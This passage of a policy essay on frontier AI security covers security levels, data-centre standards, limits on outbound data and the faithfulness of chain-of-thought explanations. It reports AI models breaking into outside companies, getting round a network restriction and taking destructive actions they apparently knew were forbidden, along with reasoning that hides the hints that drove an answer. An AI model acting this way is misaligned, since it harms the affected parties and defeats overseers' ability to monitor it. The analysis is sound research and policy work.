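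Anthropic's record in spring 2026 is a reason to treat even SL3 cautiously. The same essay says a misconfigured publishing system revealed the company's Mythos Preview model early, and that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but RAND's list for SL2 already includes training employees to avoid configuration errors and reviewing suppliers' security.

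Anthropic has also adopted some measures from higher levels. Its February 2026 risk report describes a system that allows only approved programs to run, which RAND places at SL4, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic enforces those limits through the network, but SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A lab can therefore have some SL4 protections and still fall short of SL3 overall, so determining its level requires assessing the whole organisation rather than listing its strongest measures.

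### A first draft for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The group wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they and their employers don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

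The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of US government security controls, and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. Some concern buildings and chips. It sets five levels of sensitivity for staff, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Two people must approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. Only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed can run on the systems that hold those models' weights.

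The draft is much closer to a technical standard than a promise of "strong security", but important parts are unsettled. The Task Force doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, or whether it would need the government's help. It also doesn't know whether labs can reliably detect outside data that someone has tampered with to corrupt a model. The draft makes the lab's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, responsible for accrediting its secure facilities, so a lab could approve itself unless there is an independent check.

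The cost is uncertain too. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small government and industry pilot to find out whether advanced protections are feasible and what they would cost. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and CAISI write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, including protections at SL4 and SL5. For now, the Task Force's draft has no official status.

### Models used only inside the company

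A lab's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Staff may use it for months to write code and run experiments. They may also use versions without safeguards, versions with extra training in biology or hacking, and versions trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception.

Testers and researchers need such models, but few people outside the company know they exist, and the models may run with less protection than the public product. OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models also lacked the monitoring used on its public versions when they broke into outside companies. In September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suggested that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).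 He did not link this to a specific case.

OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covers these models, because its safeguards for the Critical threshold apply even to models the company never plans to release. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that a small internal variant might never undergo the tests that would show it was Critical, and that another might fall just short of the threshold and still be more dangerous than anything the company sells.

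The essay proposes that labs keep an inventory of internal models and automatically screen each one for risk. Any model riskier than the lab's leading public model would by default get security strong enough to stop at least the attackers RAND assumes at SL4. This would be easier to introduce than SL4 across a whole company, and the lab would learn what the measures cost in practice.

Missing safeguards matter more while a model is inside the lab than after it is stolen, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safety training even from a public model. Inside the lab, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could act against the company. RAND designed its security levels for human attackers. The Task Force treats a misaligned model as another kind of insider and thinks many of the same defences would work, but it has left measures specific to such models for later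 versions of its draft.

### How other industries enforce security

Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, examined how other American industries make companies protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven compliance regimes but list eight. The table shows four of them.

| Regime | How it sets requirements | How it checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plants** | Safeguards required to hold a licence | Operators report problems, and inspectors focus on plants with repeated or serious ones | Fines, publication, or suspension or loss of the licence |
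| **Chemical plants (until 2023)** | 18 security goals, which each site chose how to meet | Officials reviewed each site's security plan | Usually a plan to correct the problem |
| **Health records** | Some fixed rules, plus each organisation's own risk assessment | Random audits, complaints and breach reports | Correction plans, fines, a public list of large breaches and, rarely, prosecution |
| **Defence contractors** | Cybersecurity rules written into contracts | At first the company's own word, now outside assessors for many firms | Loss of eligibility for contracts |

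Fixed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but companies may complete the checklist and neglect risks that aren't on it. Goals are easier to adapt to different sites. A university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building, for instance, may need good locks on that building rather than a fence around the campus. But with goals, officials must judge every plan, which takes skilled staff. Most regimes mix the two approaches, and most give a company time to fix a problem before punishing it.

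The clearest lesson is that self-assessment is unreliable. Defence contractors used to confirm their own compliance, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor login. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing organisations that had been assessing themselves. Independent checks need enough staff. The number of health-privacy investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while the caseload grew. Standards also need legal authority. The chemical regime ended in 2023 because its authority expired, and the electricity industry's voluntary rules had gaps in compliance until Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

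For frontier labs, Mitch and colleagues favour a mix of fixed basic controls and broader goals, with stricter requirements for riskier models. They think independent audits, incident reports, correction plans and rising penalties would all transfer to these labs. Because there are few frontier labs, inspectors could know each one well. In the strictest of their illustrative schemes, government specialists would try to break into the labs that train the largest models. Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million, ten times California's maximum, with further penalties for each day a failure continued. They also outline a scheme tied to federal contracts, an industry-run certificate and looser voluntary cooperation. They expect the certificate to be cheaper for labs but to have weaker requirements.

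Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach works best because there is little public data on how secure companies in these regimes are. They have much better evidence on whether companies follow the rules than on whether the rules prevent theft.

### Does strict security cost too much?

Labs have legitimate reasons to want flexibility. Attack methods change, a detailed public account of defences could help an attacker, and a lab that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect the highest security levels to restrict researchers' travel, communication and remote work. Thiergart wants labs to reach SL5, but thinks that US government clearances are too slow for an industry with many foreign staff, and that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

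A security standard could hurt smaller firms most. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier, and some give up on it. If frontier AI had similar rules, large labs might welcome them partly because they would keep competitors out.

A lab can't undo the theft of its weights the way it can change a stolen password or withdraw a faulty product. Once the file has been copied, the lab can't recall it, update its safeguards or see who is using it. This has already happened on a smaller scale. By 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

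A stolen model loses some of its value as others catch up. Earlier in 2026, IAPS estimated that China's AI industry was about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a theft might save a Chinese lab several months of work. Even a few months could matter if a new model can find software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A criminal group with no prospect of training such a model would gain much more from stealing one.

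Cost is therefore a strong argument against requiring SL5 everywhere at once, but a weak one against requiring SL3 of every frontier lab. Labs could adopt most SL3 measures without changing how the whole company works, and a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to limit who may copy it. If the requirements depended on how dangerous a model is, a small firm with an ordinary model would face only the basic ones. A small firm with a very dangerous model would need the same protection as a large one, because the theft of its model could do just as much harm.

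The higher levels need a different kind of requirement because some of their measures take years to prepare. A standard could require labs to start preparing now and define in advance which model capabilities would oblige them to finish. A lab that waited until a model proved dangerous would have to protect it for years with the security it already had.

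## What security standard must an AI data centre meet?

No published standard yet covers the security of a whole AI data centre. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST released in July, found no established standards, guidelines or best practices specific to these sites. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 experts, found no such standard either. As of early December 2026, the closest documents are the NIST draft, a European specification for the computing equipment, and the SL5 Task Force's unofficial draft for the highest level of protection. Otherwise, operators adapt general security standards written for a different kind of building.

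### How a training cluster differs from an ordinary data centre

An ordinary data centre runs thousands of separate jobs, such as websites, email and company databases. Much of the traffic that worries its security staff passes between the servers and the outside world, so they put firewalls there and inspect what goes through.

A training cluster works on one job at a time, spreading a model across as many as tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic. At each step of training, the accelerators exchange the corrections they have calculated so that they all continue from the same version of the model. The network between them therefore carries enormous amounts of data, and anything that slows it slows the whole run.

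Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware). The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder who has taken over the controller. A management network connects the controllers, and someone who gets into it may be able to reach every server in the cluster. NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators in use, calls the controllers a "potential compromise plane".

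Hardware also breaks constantly at this scale. If a cluster has 50,000 accelerators and each fails once every five years on average, about 27 fail every day. One failure can halt a run that has been going for weeks, so the lab regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. A 60-day run that saves one every three hours produces 480. The lab may delete most of them, but it has to keep some where the cluster can load them quickly, and a thief who copies any one of these has the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

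### Where ordinary standards stop fitting

The most direct study of the problem is the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published in February. The Foundation, a think tank, examined several widely used standards:

- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its SP 800-53 and SP 800-171 control catalogues, and its AI Risk Management Framework
- ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2
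- the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

It considered the simplest case, a site that trains frontier models and has one owner and one user. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were meant for, and that many of their controls still apply. But AI training breaks some of the assumptions behind them, and the Foundation identified six gaps:

| Gap | What ordinary standards tend to assume | What is different in AI training |
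|---|---|---|
| **Network traffic** | The traffic to watch crosses the edge of the data centre | Most traffic runs between accelerators, where there may be no point at which to inspect it |
| **Management network** | Dividing up the network contains a break-in | A break-in through the management controllers can spread across the cluster |
| **Hardware and suppliers** | Buyers can demand security from suppliers or go elsewhere | Many more parts run their own firmware, and few companies make them |
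| **Checkpoints** | A backup is a way to recover from failure | Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model |
| **Detection and response** | Staff can monitor traffic closely and isolate a suspect machine | There may be too much data to monitor, and stopping the run wastes costly computing time |
| **Physical security** | Locks, guards and cameras are enough for most sites | A state might pick up signals that the equipment gives off, or attack the power and cooling |

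The checkpoint gap exposes labs to sabotage as well as theft. An intruder could alter a checkpoint and wait for a chip to fail. The lab would then resume training from the altered copy, and the change would carry through to the finished model. An auditor who checked only that the lab made backups and could restore them would find nothing wrong.

The cost of stopping a run affects how people respond to alarms. If 50,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, a 12-hour halt to investigate one odd signal costs $1.2 million, which gives the manager on duty a good reason to hope the alarm is false. A standard could reduce that pressure by defining in advance which alarms require a halt. Operators would first need common names for the events, and the Foundation found no shared vocabulary for weight theft, tampering with checkpoints or sabotage of a training run.

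The Foundation proposes adapting existing standards through overlays. An overlay takes a general catalogue of controls and adds the details that a particular setting needs. SP 800-53, for instance, has a control that calls for entrance chambers with interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee, but it leaves each organisation to decide where to put them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay. It specifies that the chambers go at every entrance to and exit from an area with access to the protected models, which an inspector can check by walking round the building.

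An overlay is quicker to write than a new standard, and many security teams and auditors already know the NIST catalogue it builds on. But it only helps where it specifies what the catalogue leaves open, and there may be no good answer to give. An overlay can't create an inspection point inside a network of accelerators if the equipment doesn't have one. The Foundation recognises this and hopes that naming the gaps will lead to new mechanisms. Until then, it advises operators to start from the catalogue's strictest set of controls, guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems, and isolate the management network.

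NIST has begun writing overlays for AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments by 13 February 2026 on an outline that covers fine-tuning predictive AI. Predictive AI includes tools that forecast demand or score loan applications, and fine-tuning them is very different from training a frontier model.

### NIST's draft and what it leaves out

The data-centre draft, NIST SP 800-239, is a separate project by NIST's computer security staff and CAISI. Guo and Tomlinson start from scientific supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres and for which NIST already has a threat analysis and an overlay. They divide the AI data centre into four zones:

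- **Computing zone:** the accelerators, with the networks and software that let them train and run models.
- **Data storage zone:** training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- **Access zone:** the entrance for users, administrators and outside data, including the gateway that receives requests to the models.
- **Management zone:** the systems with which administrators configure, monitor and log everything else.

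A supercomputer has the same zones, but an AI data centre faces different risks. Its access zone may take requests from the public, including customers who query a model thousands of times to train an imitation of it. Agents inside the data centre count as insiders because they can act on their own. If customers share accelerators and the operator doesn't clear the chips' memory between jobs, one customer may be able to read traces of another's data.

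Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most serious threats, since malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. They also warn that when a training run spans several sites, attackers can try to intercept the links between them. Even with no attacker involved, a defective chip can miscalculate without producing an error message, which could make sabotage harder to recognise.

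Their main recommendations are:

- keep logs of requests and the models' responses, and watch for unusual access to models and data
- check every user, device and program each time, even when it is already inside the network
- use hardware that verifies software before it starts
- process sensitive data in a protected part of the chip that the operator can't read, a technique called confidential computing
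- require a person's approval for critical steps, such as putting a new model into service.

This is sensible advice, but nobody could certify a site against it. The draft calls for sufficient monitoring without defining how quickly an operator must notice a theft. It mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but gives no rate. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge this, describing the draft as groundwork for security guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

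The draft by Guo and Tomlinson also covers only the computing environment, leaving out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff. NIST intends to cover these topics in a related initiative, and they were on the agenda of a NIST workshop in July, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The comment period on the draft closed on 25 September, and as of early December NIST did not appear to have published a revised version or a companion document.

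Those omissions are serious because a technician with physical access to the hardware can get past many software controls. Thiergart and colleagues offer a draft of more exact rules for a building, which borrows from the US government's requirements for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The most sensitive areas must have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and shielding against escaping radio signals. At least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Most AI data centres don't need all of this, but an inspector could check nearly every item.

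NIST's draft may still become binding in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal contracts already require some companies to follow SP 800-53, which also began as guidance. A cloud company that wants government customers would have a strong reason to follow a finished version, even though the law would not require it to.

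### A European specification

In June, ETSI, one of the three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises, published firmer requirements in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). The document covers the hardware and software that run AI models in data centres and at smaller sites, and it separates what a platform "shall" do from what it "should" do.

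The mandatory rules require manufacturers to disable external physical interfaces, such as the ports used to test a chip, before the equipment leaves the factory. They also prohibit remote logins with unrestricted control of the system. The platform must start only verified software, keep each customer's share of an accelerator separate, and be able to resume training after a fault or an attack. Other protections, including control of network traffic and logs that nobody can alter, are only recommended.

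ETSI calls the specification a clear security baseline that can help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is not a harmonised European standard. It is written for designers of computing platforms, so a data centre could buy equipment that meets every mandatory rule and install it in a building with weak physical security.

### How much data may leave?

Limits on outbound data are a good test of whether these documents amount to a standard, because the requirement could be a number. They exploit the size of the weights. As IAPS notes, nobody can memorise a file of a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and it is hard to send out unnoticed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy a model of that size depends on the connection:

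10 gigabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

100 megabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The difference in speed matters because people take time to react. OpenAI needed about two and three-quarter hours to stop the model that got round a network restriction in September. In that time, the faster connection could have carried about 12 copies of a one-terabyte model, and the slower one about an eighth of a copy.

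A slow connection helps only if somebody notices the theft, though. IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years without detection, and 22 hours is very little by comparison. A usable standard would therefore have to settle several things besides the speed:

- **What counts as a copy.** A thief can round the numbers in the weights to shrink the file. If a version a quarter of the size still works well, 22 hours becomes less than six.
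- **Which routes count.** Ten connections of 100 megabits per second add up to a gigabit. The limit must apply to all of them together, including the management network, with separate rules for drives that someone could carry out.
- **The total as well as the rate.** Even a very slow connection eventually lets everything out.
- **How the site enforces the limit.** An intruder who controls the network software can raise a limit set in software. A hardware limit is harder to change, but someone still needs authority to change it.
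- **Who tests it, and what happens after an alarm.** Someone independent should try to get data out, and staff need a deadline for cutting the connection.

No existing document settles all of this. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware limits and tests, but let each lab choose its own limit based on its model's size and the attackers it expects. Two labs with identical models could set limits that differ by a factor of a hundred and both comply. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the limits Anthropic introduced in May 2025 as preliminary. Anthropic hopes eventually to make them low enough that a thief would be unlikely to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, but the announcement gives no figure. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect.

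Suppose a standard did set a figure, and let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the area that holds a one-terabyte model. That is 1% of the model, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days. The limit would also restrict honest work. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each takes up about 16.6 bits before compression, by the estimate in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models' answers. The daily allowance would cover about 4.8 billion tokens:

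80,000,000,000 bits ÷ 16.6 ≈ 4.8 billion tokens, or about 9.6 million answers of 500 tokens each

That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would send out about 104 gigabytes of text daily, which would equal the size of the whole model in about ten days. Images and video would need far more. At that volume, a thief could hide the weights in ordinary traffic, and a daily total alone would give little protection.

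Compression could help, because text generally compresses more than model weights do. In the paper's tests, AI models adapted to particular topics compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size. A lab could use this to tighten its limit roughly tenfold without serving fewer people. But other researchers are looking for ways to make weights more compressible too.

The same paper tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a powerful model may only answer yes or no to ten questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. This would make theft extremely slow, but it loses so much of the powerful model's ability that few customers would want the result. On school mathematics problems that only the powerful model had solved, the weaker model got 23% right with the powerful model's help and 19% right when a copy of itself answered the questions instead.

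Labs also have to move whole models. At 100 megabits per second, sending a one-terabyte model to 20 sites one after another would take more than 18 days. Training across several sites would suffer most, because the sites need to exchange updates constantly. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could synchronise once a day using drives carried between them.

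Limits should therefore vary by model, with the strictest on models used only inside the lab, which serve fewer people and may be the most dangerous. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an extreme version for finished models, using purpose-built sites with links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. RAND's researchers think developers could build such sites now with proven technology, but recommend them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restricted connections and fixed software would make them impractical for most other uses.

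### When the lab rents its computers

Responsibility for a breach is harder to assign when the lab doesn't run the data centre. For example, a cloud company's contractor might install a tampered management controller, which an intruder then uses to copy a lab's weights. The lab could blame the cloud company for choosing the contractor, and the cloud company could blame the lab for choosing the site. The evidence would also be split, because the cloud company has the maintenance records and the lab has the records of who used the model.

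Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. The lab wants to protect its model, the customers want to protect their data, and the operator has to protect its building from both. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a similar problem and explains that ordinary encryption can't solve it because the chips need the weights in readable form to do the calculation. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers aren't yet practical at this scale.

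Confidential computing is the best available answer, but it doesn't yet remove the need to trust the operator. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and commercial confidential computing products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. The operator's technicians are best placed to carry out such attacks.

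Labs' promises can be unclear about those technicians. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework promised strong protection against groups that included corporate spies and "internal employees", but excluded sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company was keeping this promise. The disagreement is partly over whether the promise covered staff at the cloud companies that host the weights. A good standard would avoid this disagreement by listing each control, who carries it out and who checks it.

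The operator controls the doors, guards, firmware and clearing of memory between customers, while the lab decides who may access the weights and where copies may go. Limits on outbound data need both, because the operator runs the connections but only the lab knows how large its model is and what normal use looks like. According to Wiley Rein's analysis, NIST's draft describes security as a shared responsibility but places more emphasis on operators. That emphasis is reasonable for the building and hardware, but unfair where a customer's encryption prevents the operator from seeing what it is supposed to protect.

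Labs also spread their models across several cloud companies and types of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) argues that the weights are then only as secure as the weakest of these platforms. A certificate for one site therefore shows little about how secure a model is if it also runs at ten others.

The US government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, the status that brings federal coordination and security requirements to sectors such as energy. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Designation would make an agency responsible, but that agency would still need a technical standard to apply.

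### Sites in other countries

Power shortages and slow permits are pushing AI companies to build data centres abroad, and the US government encourages exports of complete AI systems, including chips and models, to allied countries. IAPS expects many of the new sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. A foreign government may be able to tamper with equipment on its way to the site, pressure local staff or demand entry to the building, and physical security doesn't help much if the authorities can order someone to let them in.

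A standard could still give the United States and its allies some influence, because these sites depend on American chips. IAPS suggests that governments use a data-centre standard to set conditions for exports and their own purchases. An export licence could then require a certain level of protection and regular inspections. The host country would have to let the inspectors in, and the licence would need to set a penalty for refusing, such as an end to further chip deliveries. For the most dangerous models, a standard might rule out some locations.

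IAPS wants to develop the standard in phases, starting with the best current practice and building up to protection against the most capable states. That seems right, since nobody needs to solve the hardest problems before requiring separate management networks and protected checkpoints. But companies are building data centres faster than ever, so the first phase should also include whatever will be hardest to change once a site is running, such as shielded walls.

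## Is there a standard for explaining what a frontier model does?

Several documents describe a good explanation of an AI system, but as of early December 2026 none sets a test of whether a frontier model's explanations are true. Setting one is difficult partly because people want "explainability" for three different purposes.

When a bank uses a frontier model to help decide on loans, a rejected applicant wants to know why, in terms that help them challenge the decision or do better next time. The bank wants documentation from the lab on what the model does well, where it fails and which uses to avoid. A safety reviewer wants evidence about how the model works inside, for example that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test.

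An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to the others. The applicant learns nothing about their loan from a list of the model's known weaknesses, and the reviewer can't use "your income was too low" to predict what the model would do with the bank's passwords.

### What the published documents ask for

Four documents are most directly relevant. NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). ISO (2025) lists a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, on methods of explaining AI systems. The engineering association IEEE has a transparency standard, IEEE 7001. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

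| Document | Status | Whom it mainly serves | Could a frontier model fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST IR 8312** | Final report, September 2021 | Anyone who receives an explanation | No, it gives principles without scores |
| **ISO/IEC TS 6254** | Technical specification, first edition September 2025 | Researchers, industry, policymakers and users | Probably not, since its scope is to describe methods and advise on when to use them |
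| **IEEE 7001** | Standard, published in 2022 | Users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and courts | Yes, for lacking a feature |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Law, but the main duties for the systems it concerns start in December 2027 | People affected by a decision | No, the duty falls on the organisation using the model |

The four NIST principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for what it does.
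- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The explanation principle deliberately sets no level of quality, so a chatbot that gave wrong and unintelligible reasons would still satisfy it. The other principles do address quality, but in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to score explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating knowledge limits. The knowledge limits principle is also hard to apply to frontier models. A program that identifies birds should decline to name an apple, but a general-purpose model has no such obvious boundary.

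IEEE 7001 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It defines levels of transparency for each audience, and an assessor checks whether the system has what a level requires. For users, a low level requires little more than a manual, while a higher one requires a function that explains on request what the system has just done. Almost any chatbot will give a fluent explanation when asked. The explanations are supposed to give honest information about causes, but an assessor mainly checks that the function exists, not how often its explanations are right.

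Article 86 covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The bank in the example would have to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not the model's internal workings. The Act doesn't define how much detail is enough.

The EU's data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled on a case in which a phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is useful because someone can check that explanation.

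None of the four documents gives the bank much to rely on as a customer. The AI Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on them, and the EU's Code of Practice includes a form for this. The bank can see whether the lab has completed the form, but it won't learn from the form how often the model misjudges loan applications.

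### Is the stated reason the real one?

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, and many people use it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 papers that involved such reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% of them depended on a model's chain of thought being a true account of how that model worked. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

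An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. Barez and colleagues give four conditions: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the account includes every important cause, and the logic is sound. The definition is a little unsettled. They call soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can truthfully report bad reasoning, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary.

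One of the paper's examples is a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter should work out the third side, 13 cm, and answer 30 cm. If the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model might answer 32 cm and present the sum as its own work. Its written steps would look normal but would not show that the answer came from the false line in the question.

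Researchers test for this by planting hints in large numbers of questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

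The faithfulness rate is the percentage of answers changed by hints in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In March 2026 Young published results for 12 models with downloadable weights, based on 10,276 switched answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a false claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

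These figures don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young thinks the likely reasons include more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 mark every case, then marked the same cases with a keyword search backed by three other AI models. The overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. The gap was wider for hints about the professor (53.9% and 97.3%), probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, whether or not the reasoning relied on it.

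If a regulator had set a pass mark of 90%, none of the 12 models would have passed with Sonnet as the judge, but six would have passed with the other method. Qwen3.5-27B would have moved from seventh place to first. The models and their answers were the same in both cases, so a standard would have to specify the judge as well as the score.

Users usually see less than the judges did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave most things out. Either way, a loan applicant who sees only the final answer gets a poorer account than a lab that can read the reasoning.

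Hint tests may also make models look less faithful than they are, a concern that Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A model might change its answer between two runs for an unrelated reason and happen to choose the hinted option. Multiple-choice questions are also unusual because the model may hardly need its written reasoning to answer them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer.

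*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead treats reasoning as faithful when information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps. One way to check this is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. A model could mention every planted hint and still fail this check if its answer would have been the same whatever steps it wrote.

### Frontier models need to write less

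The 2026 results for frontier models make written reasoning look less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI tested which mathematics problems the model could solve without writing any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems rated at about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the problems had appeared in its training data. But if written reasoning is most faithful when a model can't solve a task without it, a large increase in what models can solve without it means that fewer tasks offer that assurance.

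OpenAI ran its own planted-change tests, in which a second AI model read Astra's reasoning and judged whether the change had influenced the answer. It generally found less evidence of that influence in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. On one set of health questions, the gap remained even when the two models' reasoning was equally long. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the change.

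On the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's. A standard that tested only one of the two texts could therefore rank the models in the wrong order for someone who relies on the other text.

AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than its predecessors', with more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though people could generally follow it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI also promises not to accept further loss of its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't state the limit, so an outsider couldn't tell if a later model had crossed it.

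### What looking inside a model can show

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations can reveal things that the text doesn't. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined memorised patterns for sums of about that size with a separate calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues use this case to show that a coherent explanation can leave out an important part of the process.

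Labs now use interpretability methods in their published safety assessments. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, telling the model more clearly what is forbidden may not fix the problem, because it already has that information.

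Evidence that a model is "aware" of breaking a rule can be ambiguous. Researchers may find a pattern of activations that tends to appear when a text involves rule-breaking. The pattern could appear because the model has recognised that its own action breaks a rule, or because it is processing a document that mentions rules. To distinguish these, researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but they have not agreed how large a change would confirm the interpretation.

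*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds it unclear how much unique practical value interpretability techniques offer, or whether they are broadly better than simpler methods. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated the statement, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It also records that some developers use interpretability to supplement their tests of model behaviour and to monitor models in use.

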